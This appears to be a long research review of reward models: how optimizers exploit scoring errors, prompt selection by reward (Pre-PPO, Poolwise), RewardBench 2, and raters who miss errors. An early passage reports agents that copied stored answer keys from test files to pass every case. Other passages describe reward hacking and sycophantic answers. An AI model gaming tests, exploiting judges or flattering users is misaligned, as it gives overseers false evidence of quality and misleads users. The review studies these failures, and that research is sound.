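Training a model, choosing among its responses and rewriting its instructions can all exploit the same scoring error. If a judge overrates long answers, training makes the model wordier, best-of-n sampling keeps the wordiest response, and a prompt optimizer adds "explain in detail". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three approaches to see which protections against such errors work for each.

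| | Changing weights | Selecting outputs | Editing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lasts | A new version of the model | The scorer and the selection rule | A text that people can read and undo |
| Usual limit | Training time and a penalty for drift | Number of responses sampled | Number of rounds, edits and examples |
| What people can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice made | Every word added or removed |
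| Main danger | The model may not learn what its size would allow | More samples reach rarer scoring errors | A small edit can change behavior greatly |

Optimizing the prompt changes the least, but whether it is the safest method depends on where the scorer's errors lie. Wahi shows this with a toy example of five possible responses, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. The average quality before optimization is 0.31. When the scorer overrates two poor responses that the model rarely gives, best-of-n with thousands of samples finds them, and average quality falls to about 0.10. A method with a limited range of adjustments, which stands in for prompt editing, can't reach them as easily and ends at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates a worthless response that the model already gives half the time, the limited method makes that response more common, and quality falls to 0.04. The example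 is arithmetic, not a test of real models, but it is enough to rule out a general safety ranking.

For the same reason, a limit on edits cannot replace the drift penalty used in reinforcement learning, which measures how much the probabilities of responses change. Best-of-n limits this drift automatically. Its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. Limiting the number of edited words gives no such bound. Adding "Always answer in French" changes almost every response with only four words, while adding a page of examples may change very little. A developer who wants to limit changes in behavior has to measure them directly, for instance by running the old and new prompts on the same questions.

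Other safeguards carry over more directly, such as having a program reject results that break a fixed requirement, whether those results came from training, selection or a new prompt. Wahi's later system blocks any prompt change that fails such a check, even if an LLM reviewer approves it. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, six changes passed both the automatic checks and the reviewer but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed them after rerunning the tests.

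Developers can also plant a canary, a question that an honest system should fail. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, when the answer key for one contract wrongly listed an ordinary period as a serious violation. Agents with access to the test computer's files passed all 47 cases, including that one, because they had copied the stored answers. Without file access, the same assistant passed 68.1%. Canaries also work for trained models and selected outputs, but they detect only leaked answers, and an agent that copied selectively could avoid them.

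Testing on questions the optimizer hasn't used helps with all three methods, but it detects only some kinds of gaming. It would reveal that a prompt had memorized particular contracts, but it would have missed the stock paragraph because the same judge would have rewarded that paragraph on new contracts too. Judges from other companies might have rewarded the same terms, so Wahi treats agreement within a panel as weaker evidence than a separate measure of the task, such as the precision figure in the contract case.

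Many products combine the three methods, so an exploit can carry over from one to the next. For example, a rewritten prompt makes a flattering style more common, best-of-n sampling picks the most flattering responses, and the developer later trains a new model on them. The limit on drift from best-of-n is then measured from the model with its rewritten prompt, not from the model the developer started with. Testing each step separately can miss the combined effect, so the developer also has to test the finished system.

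## Pre-PPO and Poolwise: choosing training data across prompts by reward score

Pairwise training determines reward scores only up to a constant for each prompt. That constant usually cancels when a prompt optimizer tries two instructions on the same questions, but not when a developer uses reward scores to choose which of millions of prompts to train on, because those scores belong to different prompts.

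### Why ByteDance kept the low-scoring prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran into this problem. The team added five million training prompts, mostly from open sources, to its original one million. Training on all six million worked no better than training on the original million. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then fell.

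The team's reward model scores a response against a reference answer from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning problems, the reference was the known correct answer. For other tasks, a Bradley–Terry reward model chose the reference as the best of several responses the model had written before reinforcement learning. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning the reward model rated the response above the reference. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references. Responses with higher scores exploited the reward model's errors more often and more severely.

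The team therefore kept the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, about 500,000, and added them to the original million. It called the method Pre-PPO because the selection comes before training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Shen and colleagues argue that the model has more to learn from low-scoring prompts and that these prompts are harder to exploit.

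Scores also ran higher in some subjects than in others, so the team normalized them within each domain before selecting prompts. Suppose mathematics prompts average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and writing prompts average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A mathematics prompt at 0.55 has a lower raw score than a writing prompt at 0.70, but it is half a standard deviation below its domain's average, while the writing prompt is two below. After normalization, the writing prompt is therefore selected first. Without this step, the selection could consist mostly of prompts from whichever subject has the lowest raw scores.

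On the team's harder test set, Pre-PPO raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Also training on mathematics and code first raised it to 35.4. Human graders gave the model with both changes 67.6 and the model trained on the original million prompts 64.4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A model one-sixth the size chose the prompts, so a developer may be able to select data with less compute.

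The evidence that low scores cause the gain is weaker. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if most of the new prompts were poor and adding fewer of them did less harm. Training on a random 10% of the new prompts would distinguish the two explanations, but the reported experiments compare Pre-PPO only with the original data and with larger shares of the new data.

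A further analysis suggests that the benefit came mainly from some kinds of prompts. The team sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how many edits it would take to turn one into another. In creative writing and role-play, Pre-PPO mostly removed prompts whose responses differed widely, while in mathematics and logic it mostly removed prompts whose responses were similar. Putting the mathematics and logic prompts back improved the results slightly. A high score therefore seems to be a reason to drop a creative prompt, which has no correct answer to check the reward against, but not a mathematics problem. Test scores during training also support this. They improved for only about 2,100 steps on tasks without a known answer, for about 2,800 on tasks where the reward model was given one, and throughout training on tasks that a program checked.

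### The opposite rule, and Apple's alternative

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the reverse. They sampled 64 responses to each of many prompts from real conversations with chatbots and scored them. They kept a prompt if its worst response scored well, was fairly long, and was not far below the best in score. They reasoned that unclear or contradictory prompts lead to poor and erratic responses. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.7 points higher on Arena-Hard after direct preference optimization on the filtered prompts than after the same training on all of them.

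The prompts, reward models and training methods all differed from ByteDance's, so both findings can be right. Many of the chatbot conversations contained nonsense or no clear question, so a low score there may well indicate a bad prompt, while in a cleaner collection it may indicate a hard one. A developer who sees only the score can't tell which. Both methods also assume that scores on different prompts can be compared.

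Apple avoided part of this problem by selecting prompts for consistent judgments instead of high or low scores. It measured consistency in two ways. "Ranking cohesion" measures whether the raters' preference labels agree with the order implied by the responses' predicted helpfulness, and "helpfulness cohesion" measures whether the raters' helpfulness labels agree with the predicted rewards. The free constant cannot affect ranking cohesion, which depends only on the order of responses to one prompt. The method also compares only prompts with similar meanings, which avoids some comparisons between unlike subjects. The new prompts raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 7%. The method probably removes many subjective prompts, on which graders tend to disagree.

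### When every ranking is right but the selection is wrong

Suppose a developer has four responses, two to prompt A and two to prompt B, and wants to keep the best two. People have rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, but the developer sees only the reward scores.

| Response | Reward score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 5.0 | 2 |
| A, second | 4.0 | 1 |
| B, first | 3.0 | 4 |
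| B, second | 2.5 | 3 |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, so its within-prompt accuracy (how often it orders two responses to the same prompt as the labels do) is 100%. But the two highest scores belong to prompt A's responses, whose ratings average 1.5, while prompt B's average 3.5. The developer would have done better to pick two responses at random, which would have an expected average rating of 2.5.

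Adding 3 to both of B's scores gives 6.0 and 5.5, which fixes the selection. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same, however, so pairwise training does not favor the corrected scores. The constant matters when a developer keeps the top share of a mixed pool or accepts everything above one threshold. Standard benchmarks for reward models would not detect the problem because they compare responses within a prompt.

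### How Poolwise measures selection

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose a test of the selection itself. They start with a pool of responses to many prompts, each with a reward score and an independent measure of quality. They keep the 30% of responses with the highest scores and calculate their average quality. They compare this average with the results of random selection and of the best selection the quality labels would allow, and report within-prompt accuracy separately.

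They used the test to find out whether a reward model selects better after learning how good the responses to each prompt are on average. Their data came from NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, in which one person rated each response from 0 to 4. The squared error that a regression model minimizes splits into two parts. For the responses to one prompt, let r be the model's scores, h the ratings, and e = r − h the errors, with a bar for an average. Then

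average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The first part measures the model's error in the differences between the responses' scores, and the second measures its error in their average score. In the example above, both of prompt A's scores are 3 points too high, so the first part is zero and the second is 9.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models under three conditions. One group learned from the full loss, with correct averages. For the second, the researchers shuffled the averages so that each prompt got the average of another. The third learned only from the differences within each prompt. They trained five copies in each condition on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, then tested them on 1,123 new prompts. The results for models with 1.7 billion parameters were:

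| What the model learned about each prompt's average | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| Shuffled average | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| No average | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| Random selection | – | 2.850 |
| Best possible selection | – | 3.808 |

The models that never learned an average had the highest within-prompt accuracy but selected responses rated 0.118 points lower than those selected by the models with correct averages. The gap was in the same direction in all five pairs of copies, with an uncertainty range of 0.072 to 0.160. Models with correct averages achieved about 52% of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 39% for those without. Models about a third the size showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.095 points.

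Ordinary Bradley–Terry training did worse still in a separate experiment on pairs from HelpSteer2. The set it selected averaged 3.042, compared with 3.222 for regression with correct averages. The two methods were almost equal at picking the best of four responses to one prompt, and their difference of 0.016 points could be chance. Most of the gap therefore came from choosing between prompts. NVIDIA's earlier finding that regression and Bradley–Terry training perform about equally may hold for ranking responses to one prompt but not for filtering a whole dataset.

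### Subtracting each prompt's average made selection worse

To remove the free constant, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write 12 extra responses to each of 378 prompts, scored them, and subtracted their average score from the scores of the candidate responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank. If differences between prompts were only noise, the subtraction should have improved the selection.

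Subtraction made the selection worse for all six open reward models studied, lowering the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With raw scores, the averages had been 3.20 to 3.33. The largest loss was for an eight-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Subtraction replaced half of the responses selected by that model's raw scores. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the overall average fell by half of the 0.66-point difference, or 0.33.

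Some prompts get better responses than others. If all four answers to an easy question are excellent, a good selection should keep them all, while a confusing request may have no answer worth keeping. Subtracting each prompt's average score gives a typical answer to the easy question about the same score as a typical answer to the confusing request. This subtraction moved selections away from the prompts with the best-rated responses and toward those with the worst.

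The researchers also measured how much a perfect choice between prompts could gain without changing any reward model's ranking within a prompt. With raw scores, the gain would have been 0.36 to 0.48 points, while correcting the remaining mistakes within prompts would have added only 0.035 to 0.055. These estimates are somewhat too high because the researchers treated one person's rating of each response as the truth, but the contrast suggests that within-prompt accuracy was not what limited selection here.

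On a test where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, subtraction also cut the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, selection got worse for five of the six models, but the decline was clear for only four. On HelpSteer, two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points, respectively.

The size of the loss depended on which models had written the extra responses. Subtracting only part of the average usually didn't help, and formulas that combined the raw score with the average didn't clearly improve on the raw score alone.

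### Why raw scores carried useful information

Pairwise training allows scores to differ arbitrarily between prompts, but they may still share a scale, because one network scores every response and what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest two reasons this might happen, though they call both speculation. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with only a few responses each, so one scale may be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons whatever the prompt. If thousands of pairs train the network to score factual errors lower, it will probably give low scores to all four responses to a prompt when all four contain errors, even though no one compared them with responses to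 other prompts.

Their experiment shows that the differences between prompts are at least systematic. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models and averaged the rewards. A linear formula using only a numerical representation of the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variation in one reward model's averages. This doesn't prove that the variation reflects quality. A reward model that gave every coding response two extra points would also be highly predictable, but it would choose badly between code and poetry.

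Poolwise provides better evidence on quality because it includes human ratings. Across HelpSteer prompts, the average reward score and average human rating correlated at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of this correlation arises because both averages cover the same four responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the scores of two responses with the ratings of the other two, the correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38 with each other, so the reward models did fairly well. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation measured on the same responses dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful information came from scoring each response together with its prompt.

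Raw scores also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. In HelpSteer2, human helpfulness ratings hardly varied between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Responses to longer prompts tended to score lower even when people rated them about the same. A fixed threshold can therefore fail on new data. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2.

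A more direct remedy is to collect the missing comparisons, those between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examined this approach using a reward model in place of human raters. It found that these comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between responses to the same prompt, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. It isn't clear how well the method would work with human labels, because people may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a tax explanation.

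Better selection has also not yet led to a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtraction. The filters chose quite different data, but LLM judges preferred neither model over the other, and neither clearly beat the starting model. The training runs were small and the judges often changed their verdicts when the responses were reordered, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

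### Whether reference answers remove the problem

Pre-PPO's reward model compares each response with a reference for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the score. But the score also depends on how good the reference is. Suppose the model writes a response of true quality 8 to one prompt, whose reference has quality 9, and a response of quality 5 to another, whose reference has quality 4. The first response scores below 0.5 and the second scores above it, so Pre-PPO would keep the first prompt and drop the second, even though the model has more room to improve on the second.

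For mathematics, this is a minor concern because every reference is a correct answer. For creative writing, the reference is only the model's highest-scoring response, and the reward model that scored it may overrate length or a certain style. Normalizing within each domain corrects for references that are weaker on average in one subject, but not for differences in reference quality between two writing prompts. It also hides any real difference in difficulty between domains.

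Poolwise's subtraction experiment also scored responses relative to others for the same prompt, and this made selection worse. That result doesn't directly apply to Shen and colleagues' work, because they were looking for prompts a model could still learn from, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were looking for good responses. A relative score may be the right one for finding such prompts, but no experiment has yet compared it with an absolute score.

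Reference answers also can't correct a reward model that misjudges how a response compares with its reference. ByteDance's researchers found responses that scored above 0.5 but were worse than their references, which is an error within a single prompt. Choosing low-scoring prompts avoids some of these errors but doesn't fix them.

### Selecting by success rate

When a program can check the answers, developers usually select prompts by how often the model succeeds. Success rates are comparable across prompts if the checks are reliable, so the free constant does not arise. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers are correct, the algorithm pushes each wrong answer down three times as strongly as it pushes each correct one up. If all eight are correct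 or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, found that the most useful prompts were of intermediate difficulty and left the model uncertain about what to write. The set of such prompts changes as the model improves, so the team used past results to find candidates and then checked them with the current model. Training was up to 2.3 times as fast with similar accuracy. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, chose questions without using answers, by measuring how much each question changed the probability of the model's own first few words of reasoning. In one test, 28 problems chosen this way from a set of 1,389 mathematics problems gave the same average accuracy as the full set, 40.1%,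 compared with 39.2% for 28 random problems.

The gains over random choice are often this small. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that scores prompts before the model answers them. For the same amount of generated text, the filter helped two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points.

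## RewardBench 2: testing whether reward models prefer the better answer

Before developers use a reward model to train a policy or select data, they need to know whether it scores better answers higher. The simplest test is to measure its within-prompt accuracy on preference pairs it did not see in training.

This test measures how well a reward model predicts raters, including their mistakes. Suppose raters choose the correct answer on 80% of pairs and a confident but wrong answer on the rest. A reward model that matched every choice they made would score 100%, while one that always picked the correct answer would score 80%.

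Accuracy on unseen pairs can also rise for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's public preference data. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave the models each response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The best score rose to 0.84, although none of these measurements shows whether a response is true.

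### One good answer among four

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. The worse response in each pair has a verifiable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The benchmark had weaknesses besides those NVIDIA's researchers identified. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Some labels were also debatable. In *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), people who judged a sample of RewardBench pairs agreed with the labels on only 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs.

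Ai2 published *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025 to replace the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had typed to chatbots. The team checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

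| Domain | Prompts | How the team established which answer was right | Best overall model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the requirement | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Most common answer from strong models, then a person checked | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a person checked | 96.7 |
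| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answered an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand, with help from AI | 81.2 |

The precise instructions include answering without the letter "u". All four responses to such a prompt come from the same model, so that they differ in whether they follow the instruction but little in general quality. In the focus domain, a user might ask for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response would describe the bomb's environmental effects instead.

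The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "violet" 1.5 and "brown" 1.2. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "violet" is five times the gap between "violet" and "brown." A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer "red" more strongly than it would learn to avoid wrong colors. RewardBench 2 therefore gives full marks only if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right answers.

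The labels are better grounded than raters' preferences, but their reliability varies by domain. Factuality and focus make up just over half of the prompts, and no person checked every example in either domain. For factuality, the team had GPT-4o label which responses were accurate and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four, then discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two disagreed. Any error the two models shared would have stayed in the dataset. The final score gives each domain equal weight, so a question in the ties domain counts nearly five times as much as one in the focus domain. The benchmark also doesn't test selection across prompts.

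### Why scores fell, and the best scores since

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.0 on the first and 76.5 on the second. Part of the drop comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time will beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors are independent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the questions back into pairs, leaving out ties, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 90.1% of them, compared with a score of 79.5 on the full benchmark. The two averages weight the domains differently, but the format can clearly lower a model's score by many points even if the model judges each pair just as well.

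The highest score in Malik and colleagues' list is 84.1, from the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose domain scores are in the table above. *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026) still found Skywork's model the best on average across three reward-model benchmarks. A judge that applied written criteria did better than Skywork's model on precise instructions (81.9 against 64.1) but worse on safety (72.4 against 96.7). In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a judge look up reference answers and run code before deciding, and report that this consistently beats ordinary LLM judges. The general-purpose models in Malik and colleagues' list date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

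### Popular answers and polished mistakes

RewardBench 2 measures correctness but not popularity. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) measures both separately. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has one set of 16,038 votes from Arena and another of 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, marked right or wrong by software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, agreed with 67% of the votes, but when shown a working program and a broken one, it picked the working one only 54% of the time. A developer who saw only the first figure would have overestimated its ability to judge code. Both sets apply the same labels to every user, unlike benchmarks for individual users' preferences.

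*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a response's style can lead a reward model to miss an error. GPT-4o wrote right and wrong responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response had the more elaborate style, the model with the best overall score preferred the right response 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

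This weakness can be fixed. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a score of 93.5% on the same hard comparisons for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on all 40 million pairs. Many older reward models that developers can still download score below 50%.

### Whether a high score leads to a better model

Developers usually use reward models to improve language models, so the benchmark score matters only if it predicts that improvement. Testing this means training a separate policy with each reward model, which takes a lot of compute.

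Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models. Each one scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used each reward model's scores to build preference pairs and train a copy of Llama by direct preference optimization. Visitors to Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The best scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that implies the best would win 56% of the time against the worst. Llama scored 1178 before this training, and four of the nine reward models failed to improve it.

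Among these nine models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to score lower on Arena. Agreement with past Arena votes predicted Arena scores better than correctness did, partly because similar voters produced both the past votes and the scores. The team's best measure, which emphasized each reward model's weakest categories, had a correlation of 0.80 with the Arena scores (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). That figure is probably too high, because the team picked the measure from many it had compared on only nine models.

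RM-Bench has even less evidence of this kind. Its correlation of 0.55 with the quality of trained models comes from four reward models, each tested on three kinds of task.

Malik and colleagues ran larger experiments and found that how well the benchmark predicted results depended on how they used the reward model. It predicted best-of-n results well. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 responses to each question in a set of standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

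For reinforcement learning, the benchmark mostly separated terrible reward models from adequate ones. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model. Nine of them, all reasonably good and closely matched to the policy, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but the models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tests, up from 54.1. The best of these trained models came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Across the nine, the correlation between benchmark score and trained model performance, calculated from the published results, is −0.26. For best-of-n, where the same nine produced results from 48.0 to 53.8, the correlation is 0.71. Three reward models trained on reversed labels scored 42 or less on the benchmark, and the models trained with them scored only 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

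The narrow range may make the nine reward models look more alike than they were. For each one, the team reported the best version of the policy saved during training, so the results would not show whether a weaker reward model made the policy worse later on. A developer without good tests can't tell when to stop training to get that best version.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

The other five reward models had high benchmark scores but worked badly in training. Three had been built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu. The other two came from Tulu but had learned only from Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Some of the runs allow a fairly direct comparison:

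| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu only | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu only | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Starting the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, with the same preference data, raised its benchmark score but made the policy trained with it worse. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The preference data also mattered. Tulu's data included responses from the Tulu model itself, so a reward model trained on it had already been trained on the kind of differences it would later have to judge. A reward model trained mostly on responses from other models may have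 learned to detect differences that rarely arise between two of the policy's responses.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-based reward models were the best at picking among 16 responses from the same Tulu model. Best-of-n requires only that the reward model rank the responses correctly, and the model generating them never changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves away from its starting point, and the reward model has to keep scoring its new responses. Malik and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Noam Razin and colleagues that training depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's responses to a prompt. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them nearly equal scores gives the policy little to learn from. The experiments don't show which of these causes was responsible, and they involved only one policy.

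For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself. For best-of-n, downloading the top model is reasonable.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on a policy. Lai and colleagues studied LLM judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, matched 74.7% and 74.1% of the labels on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 pairs. The team trained the same Qwen3-8B policy separately with each judge. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on other tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

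The difference may lie in the judges' reasons. In one example, a user says they froze during a presentation. The better response comforts the user and offers a list of tips, while the other explains the role of the amygdala. A judge picks the first, but only because it uses bullet points. The verdict counts as correct, yet a policy rewarded for that reason will learn to write bullet points.

To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini did this by combining the human raters' comments. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation named the same deciding factor. By this standard, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Counting only correct verdicts with matching reasons lowered their scores to 30.6% and 44.5%.

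On HelpSteer3, plain label accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' later performance, and the stricter score had a correlation of 0.95. Lai and colleagues do not say how many judges these figures cover, but their published scores fit both correlations if there were seven judges. With so few, a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.9 could easily have produced the observed 0.37.

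The contrast also depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the other six judges, the correlation is 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can be accurate and still ruin a policy, but weak evidence that label accuracy is generally a poor predictor. Gemini's double role is another limitation, since a judge with a valid reason that Gemini didn't think of would lose marks. People checked a sample of 53 cases and mostly agreed with Gemini's decisions.

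The team's training experiment is more persuasive because it changed the judges' reasons directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B to match labels and another to match both labels and reasons. Training on labels alone raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 before training to 59.4 with the label-only judge and 61.7 with the judge trained on both. With smaller judges, it reached 57.6 with the label-only judge and 59.7 with the one trained on both. A small judge with no extra training gave 58.1, slightly better than the small label-only judge.

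## Experiments on raters who approve wrong answers

A reward model trained on people's choices will reward any error those people overlook. Researchers have studied this by varying the style of responses and counting the errors raters miss, and by training models on raters' approval and checking whether the models' answers improve. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. Work from 2025 and 2026 has re-examined several of these experiments, and some of the original conclusions now look weaker.

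### Confident responses and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses for overall quality and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same responses. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

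Raters may give factual errors little weight because they don't notice them. To test this, the researchers added hidden instructions that made five models write either cautiously or assertively. The crowdworkers' guidelines told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the percentage of responses that each group marked as factually wrong.

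| Style the model was told to use | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No special style | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

As the responses became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and checked only about 60 responses per style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. The crowdworkers probably checked little. They earned 60 pence per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses.

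Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This may be because good responses sound more confident, but a reward model trained on these scores could learn to reward confidence itself.

### Agreement with the user's views

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a response predicted raters' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A simple formula based on these features predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness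 also made a response more likely to be chosen.

The researchers also tested whether raters could resist sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between a response that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic response was the one that another reward model rated most convincing out of 4,096 attempts.

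Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, but the analysis of Anthropic's data did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them for three datasets. An LLM judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On a test sample, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human graders 92% of the time. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

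| Type of claim | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

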